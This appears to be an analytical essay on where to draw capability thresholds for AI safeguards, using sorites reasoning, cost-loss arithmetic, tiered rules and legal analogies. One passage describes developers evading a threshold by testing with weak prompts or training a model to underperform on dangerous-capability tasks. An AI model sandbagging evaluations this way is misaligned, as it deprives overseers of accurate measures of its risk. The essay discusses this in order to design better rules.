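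*Do we really need a new definition of dyslexia?*, a commentary on a condition that also lacks a sharp boundary, gives the reasoning behind such cut-offs. Many doctors agree that the benefits of medication outweigh its side effects from a systolic blood pressure of about 140 upward, even though a patient at 139 does not differ in kind from one at 141.

Doctors can therefore justify a cut-off even where the scale has no natural break. AI developers can use the same method, but they have much less evidence than doctors, who can count deaths at each level of blood pressure and run trials of the treatment.

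### The argument from small steps

The objection to lines on a continuous scale has an ancient form, the sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap. If taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap. Applied to a test that scores models from 0 to 100, the argument runs:

1. A model that scores 0 does not need safeguards.
2. If a model does not need safeguards, neither does a model that scores one point higher.
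3. Therefore a model that scores 100 does not need safeguards.

Something must be wrong with the argument that relies on one point never making the difference, because it works equally well in reverse. If a model that scores 100 needs safeguards, then by the same reasoning a model that scores 0 needs them too.

The mistake is in the claim that a single point never makes a difference, which seems convincing because it is probably true of any particular point. Suppose there is a lowest score at which a model needs safeguards, and it is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Any particular step, such as the one from 49 to 50, has a 99% chance of making no difference, but one of the 100 steps from 0 to 100 must make a difference. Someone who checks the steps one at a time will find it safe to assume that each makes no difference, but will reach a false conclusion by assuming this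 of all of them.

The argument fails even without such a hidden boundary. If each point adds $1 million of expected damage a year, a developer might reasonably ignore one point, but 100 points add $100 million.

A cut-off can mark a real difference between models well below it and models well above it, even if the models right next to it hardly differ. If models that score below 30 are harmless and models that score above 70 are deadly, a line at 50 is much better than a line at 5 or 95. Often nobody can give a reason to draw the line at 50 rather than 49, but that doesn't make every line equally good or mean that people would do better without one.

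The range of sensible lines also depends on what the line is for. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, law professor Kolber (2021) imagines 100 women standing in order of height while somebody has to say where "tall" begins. That person has no good way to choose without knowing whether the tall women are to reach a high shelf or play professional basketball. Kolber thinks American juries face the same problem. They decide whether a reckless killing was manslaughter or murder, a difference of degree, and courts do not normally tell them what sentence each verdict carries.

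Kolber thinks judges make a related mistake when they borrow a precedent from a state that uses the same words but imposes different punishments. People who compare safety frameworks could easily make the same mistake. If two companies define a "high" capability in identical words, but one responds by monitoring users and the other by stopping development, they have not agreed on a line in any useful sense.

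### Reasons to have a line

If a cut-off is fixed in advance, a developer knows when to start work on safeguards that take a long time to build, which it would not know if its duty were to protect each model in proportion to its danger.

Vague wording reduces this benefit because it makes the cut-off gradual again. Suppose assessors might place the line anywhere from 45 to 55, with equal probability. A developer's chance of having to add safeguards then rises steadily from zero to 100% as its model's score rises from 45 to 55. *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) shows that such uncertainty can be useful, since it smooths out the incentives that a simple legal standard creates and so better suits people in different circumstances. But a company that wants to release its model will tend to choose the reading that favours it.

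Hard cut-offs also help rival companies coordinate. Anterola and colleagues argue that when companies use thresholds that outsiders cannot compare or audit, any of them can loosen its standards while claiming to be as careful as the rest, which puts pressure on the others to follow. A shared cut-off makes such loosening visible. Its exact position matters less than whether companies share it.

A further reason is that people judge risks differently once they want a particular answer. A company that has spent heavily on a model, and expects a rival to release a similar one next month, has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that deciding beforehand what risk is acceptable limits this motivated reasoning. It admits that the pressure may then shift to the estimate of the risk, and suggests asking different assessors about different stages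 of an attack, so that none of them can see what answer would permit the release. A cut-off helps less when nobody can tell which side of it a model is on, as in the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described for biology.

Simple lines are also easier to enforce. In 1976 the US Supreme Court let police arrest a man without a warrant because his offense, possessing stolen mail, was a felony. Kolber objects that the common-law rule behind the decision dates from a time when even kidnapping was not a felony, so the category had grown far beyond the serious crimes it once covered. He suspects the rule's real attraction was that police officers could apply it. Legal thresholds based on training compute are likewise easy to check, and their meaning also changes as algorithms improve.

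Finally, the available responses may come only in discrete steps. A commenter on *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a LessWrong post about replacing stepped penalties with formulas, points out that the police cannot pull a driver 90% of the way over, and a court cannot send someone 90% to jail. Likewise, a developer cannot build nine-tenths of a secure facility and expect nine-tenths of the protection. If a response has steps, there has to be a cut-off somewhere, even where the risk rises smoothly. This argument covers only some safeguards, because a developer can adjust others by degrees, for example by admitting fewer customers or monitoring a larger share of conversations.

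### What a line costs

In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), Kolber introduced a distinction between smooth and bumpy legal rules. A rule is *smooth* if a gradual change in the facts produces a gradual change in the legal result, and *bumpy* if a small change in the facts sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he argued that the leading theories of punishment are smooth while much of the criminal law is bumpy.

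Accident law used to rely more on hard cut-offs than it does now. In many American states, an injured person whose carelessness contributed even slightly to the accident could not recover any compensation. Most states have since adopted some form of comparative negligence. In its pure form, someone who was 10% at fault loses 10% of the compensation.

Bumpy rules treat similar cases very differently, which is unfair if the people affected have done nearly the same thing. The unfairness matters less for AI models than for prisoners. A company whose model scores 51 can afford safeguards that its rival avoids at 49, whereas the defendant in Kolber's example faced a 30-year minimum sentence because he had traded an automatic weapon in a drug deal. However, the model that scores 49 is no safer for the public than the one that scores 51.

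Kolber's other complaint, which applies better to AI, is that a bumpy rule set slightly wrong makes some results badly wrong, whereas a smooth rule set slightly wrong makes every result slightly wrong. Suppose that safeguards should start at 50 but the rule says 55. Models between the two get no protection. Under a smooth rule that requires 1% of full protection per point, a five-point error leaves each model short by 5% of full protection. If models are spread evenly along the scale, the total shortfall is about the same in both cases. The bumpy rule is worse only if one large lapse does more damage than many small ones, which seems likely when a single unprotected model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

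A cut-off can also give false reassurance about the models below it. Suppose nine models each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a tenth has a 5% chance. A rule that covers only the tenth leaves most of the total risk unaddressed. By Anterola and colleagues' figures for cyber attacks, a model just below their proposed threshold would add about three-quarters as much harm as Claude Mythos Preview, which is above it.

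Companies may also game a threshold. A developer whose model is slightly above it could test the model with weaker prompts, stop training early, or train it to do badly on the relevant tasks. Besides weakening the rule, this could mislead anyone looking for natural breaks. Imagine 21 models with scores from 40 to 60, one at each point, and a threshold at 50. If the developers of the five models from 50 to 54 get their measured scores down to 49, there will be six models at 49 and none from 50 to 54. A researcher who saw only the results would find a cluster just below the threshold and a gap just above it, and might conclude that the threshold marks a natural break. Moving the threshold would expose the mistake, because the gap would move with it.

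People do not always bunch just below a threshold. In Finland, speeding fines jump once a driver exceeds the limit by more than 20 km/h, because above that point they depend on income. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no bunching of drivers just below that speed. Drivers were not indifferent to fines, since the size of the ticket briefly affected whether they reoffended. AI developers are more likely to bunch than Finnish drivers because they know exactly where the threshold is, measure their own models before anyone else does, and may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

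### Deriving a line from costs and losses

The doctors' reasoning about 140 has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model is either dangerous or not, and the probability that it is dangerous is p. Safeguards cost C, which includes the benefits lost when they get in the way of legitimate users. If the model is dangerous, they avert a loss L. Without safeguards the expected loss is p × L, and with them the developer pays C for certain. Safeguards are therefore worthwhile when

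p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If the loss is 50 times the cost of safeguards, the developer should apply them once the probability of danger exceeds 2%. Waiting until the model is probably dangerous would be a serious mistake, because the net loss from failing to protect a dangerous model is 49 times the loss from protecting a harmless one. If the safeguards would avert only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 4%.

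A developer can use the rule even when experts disagree. If nine equally credible experts put the chance of danger at zero and a tenth puts it at 30%, the average is 3%, which is above the 2% break-even point, so the developer should apply the safeguards. At exactly 2%, applying safeguards and doing without them have the same expected cost, C. A test that settled the question would leave the developer paying for safeguards only 2% of the time, so it would be worth buying at any price up to 98% of C. If the safeguards can wait for the result, the developer should test first.

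To turn the critical probability into a capability threshold, we need to know how the probability of danger rises with a model's score. Suppose it follows the S-shaped curve

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(s − 70)/w))

where s is the score and w measures how uncertain we are about where danger begins. At a score of 70 the chance of danger is 50%. The table shows where the line should go.

| Loss compared with cost | Critical probability | Line if w = 5 | Line if w = 1 |
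|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 10 times | 10% | 59 | 68 |
| 50 times | 2% | 51 | 66 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 35 | 63 |

With a loss 50 times the cost and w = 5, the line should be almost 20 points below the score at which the probability of danger reaches 50%. Better knowledge of where danger begins would reduce w and let the developer raise the line by 15 points, even with no change in the models. This effect of uncertainty is a reason to apply safeguards when a developer cannot rule out a capability, which is the standard OpenAI and Anthropic have used. The standard also needs a number, because a developer can never rule out a capability completely.

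A gap in models' scores makes such a line easier to apply but does not determine where it should go. Suppose that w is 5 and that some models score between 30 and 40, others between 65 and 75, and none in between. Someone who puts the loss at 50 times the cost will draw the line at 51, in the gap, and no model will be a doubtful case. Someone who puts it at 1,000 times the cost will draw the line at 35, in the middle of the weaker group. Someone who puts it at twice the cost will draw the line within the stronger group. They disagree about where to draw the line because they value the loss differently.

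A hard cut-off would be easier to justify if the danger itself jumped at a particular score. Suppose the probability of danger rose from 0.1% to 60% at a score of 50. Everyone who thought the potential loss was between about 1.7 and 1,000 times the cost of precautions would then draw the line at 50, even if they disagreed about what a life is worth. If the danger rose gradually, people who disagreed about that would draw the line at different scores.

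Regulators' cut-offs for the same harm can differ by a factor of 100,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that for an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a likelihood of one in a million a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels accept only one in 100 billion. Few regulators have derived such figures from costs and benefits, and most seem to have copied them from other industries or countries. According to the paper, governments are the most legitimate bodies to choose a figure for AI, but companies already choose one implicitly every time they release a model.

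### Five designs compared

A single cut-off is only one way to base a developer's duties on a model's capability, and an invented example makes it easier to compare the alternatives. Suppose four models have capability scores of 40, 49, 51 and 60 and, without safeguards, would cause expected damage of $20 million, $37 million, $43 million and $80 million a year, respectively. The developer can pay people to review any share of a model's work. Reviewing a share x prevents that share of the damage and costs $50 million × x², because the hardest cases to review come last.

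If a share x is reviewed, the total cost in millions of dollars for a model that would cause damage D is D × (1 − x) + 50x². This is lowest when x = D/100, so the ideal share to review is 20% for the weakest model and 80% for the strongest. The table compares five rules with having no rule. The fourth column shows how much a developer would save in review costs by lowering a model's score from 51 to 49, a measure of the temptation to game the rule.

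| Rule | Share reviewed at 40, 49, 51 and 60 | Damage left plus review costs | Saving from 49 instead of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | $180 million | None |
| Single line: 80% from a score of 50 | 0%, 0%, 80%, 80% | $146 million | $32 million |
| Warning buffer: the same, but from 45 | 0%, 80%, 80%, 80% | $148 million | None |
| Three tiers: 30% from 35, 50% from 50, 80% from 60 | 30%, 30%, 50%, 80% | $131 million | $8 million |
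| Sliding scale: the ideal share | 20%, 37%, 43%, 80% | $130 million | $2 million |
| Limit on risk: at most $20 million of damage left | 0%, 46%, 53%, 75% | $133 million | $4 million |

The sliding scale does best because the rule-maker is assumed to know the ideal share for every model. Three tiers do almost as well, since small departures from the ideal add little to the total cost. For example, reviewing 30% of the work of the model at 49, instead of 37%, adds only about $250,000. A few well-chosen tiers can therefore provide most of the benefit of a sliding scale, and outsiders can check three requirements more easily than a different one for every model. Tiers also reduce the temptation to game the rule, though they add new thresholds where gaming is possible.

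These results depend on how the cost of safeguards rises. If reviewing a share x cost $30 million × x, every extra percentage point would cost the same, and partial review would never be best. The developer should review everything when the expected damage exceeds $30 million and nothing when it doesn't. This means a hard cut-off at a score of about 46, even though the danger rises smoothly.

The buffer is meant to allow for errors and delays, so it looks slightly wasteful in the table, where the example assumes exact scores and safeguards that start working at once. If safeguards take six months to build and the best models gain 15 points a year, the developer must start when a model is still 7.5 points below the line. If the test has a standard error of two points, the developer needs about another 3.3 points to be 95% confident that the model is not already over the line, which makes the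 buffer about 11 points. Google's alert thresholds work on this principle, although they prompt an investigation rather than full safeguards. *The Blood Pressure "Uncertainty Range"* makes a similar proposal in medicine, calling the 140/90 line arbitrary and offering a range as a practical way to handle doubtful diagnoses. If entering the buffer triggers full safeguards, developers still have a reason to aim for a score just below it. In the example, a developer would still save $32 million by scoring 44 instead of 46.

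A limit on risk is the most direct way to express what people care about, and other industries use such limits. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The British approach combines two hard lines with a sliding scale, and its cost test is stricter than the C/L rule. If "grossly" means ten times, a developer whose safeguards would avert a loss 50 times their cost should apply them at a 0.2% chance of danger instead of 2%.

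The weakness of a risk limit is that somebody has to estimate the risk. Suppose the developer of the model at 60 estimates the damage at $27 million instead of $80 million. It will conclude that reviewing 26% of the model's work is enough, and about $59 million of damage will remain, nearly three times the limit. An error of that size would not be surprising for AI. Whoever sets a risk limit also has to specify which risks it covers. The American space industry once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards, then replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A company that keeps its risks from weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control each just below a separate limit may be running nearly three times the risk that any one limit allows.

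*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends combining the two approaches. A rule-maker first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out the capability at which a model would exceed it. Companies mainly use that capability threshold to make decisions. Risk estimates would inform the threshold without determining it. This looks sensible because the rule-maker considers the uncertain estimate when setting the threshold, before a particular release depends on the answer. The rule-maker must still revise the threshold when safeguards, attackers or the terms of release change.

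### Comparing each model with the last one

All of these designs can fail if the rule measures danger from a moving starting point. Companies often assess *marginal risk*, the amount that a new model adds to existing risk. Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than $5 million a year to the expected damage from models already available. Ten successive releases that each add $4 million a year will all pass, but together they will add $40 million a year. This policy repeats the reasoning of the sorites argument, because it judges each small step separately and never limits the total.

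Competition makes this worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company counts its rivals' models as part of the background, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, either model alone enables $40 million of damage a year, and attackers can switch freely between them. Safeguards cost each company $6 million. If only one company adopts them, attackers use the other's model and the safeguards prevent no damage. If both adopt them, they spend $12 million and prevent $40 million of damage. If neither does, the damage occurs even though each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk.

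Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one achieves little and may seriously disadvantage legitimate users. But the capability may still be dangerous, and society may still need other protections.

The companies' own definitions use fixed baselines, so small increments still add up. A regulator could also keep a running total, so that ten additions of $4 million count as $40 million no matter who made them. Either way, the rule should state the increase in absolute terms because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* observes, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

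### Common thresholds

No company alone can solve the problem of the two equal models, which is the main argument for a common threshold. The companies' policies still differ widely. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 METR count in which nine of twelve published policies had capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Any company could set a stricter threshold, and auditors could compare companies even before a regulator had the power to punish them. They think companies could agree on a cyber attack threshold at the level of OpenAI's High threshold, because Google's single cyber threshold describes roughly the same harm. Companies can't yet agree on one at OpenAI's Critical level, since neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent. Even at the lower level, a model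 could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's, which depends on expected harm.

For automated AI research, they would measure the pace of progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. They consider this method ready to use and compatible with the language of all three companies. They propose no figure for biology because the evidence is too limited. A common threshold can be set without a natural break, but only with a measurement that rivals will accept, and biology does not yet have one.

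Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) favors graduated duties set by governments. For AI systems that do AI research on their own, it proposes boundaries that tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increase. For other dangerous capabilities, it proposes legislation that authorizes a series of measures in advance, starting with demands for information and testing, moving to safeguards, monitoring and conditions on release, and ending if necessary with limits on computing power or stronger public control. It also calls for governments to test the most advanced models before release, and for a debate about whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits.

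The proposal resembles the tiers in the example, with the mildest measures starting early enough that setting a threshold in slightly the wrong place does little harm. Someone must still decide where each measure begins, and the last steps are large because a developer either has access to more computing power or does not. The upper boundaries would therefore need the firmest evidence and the widest buffers.
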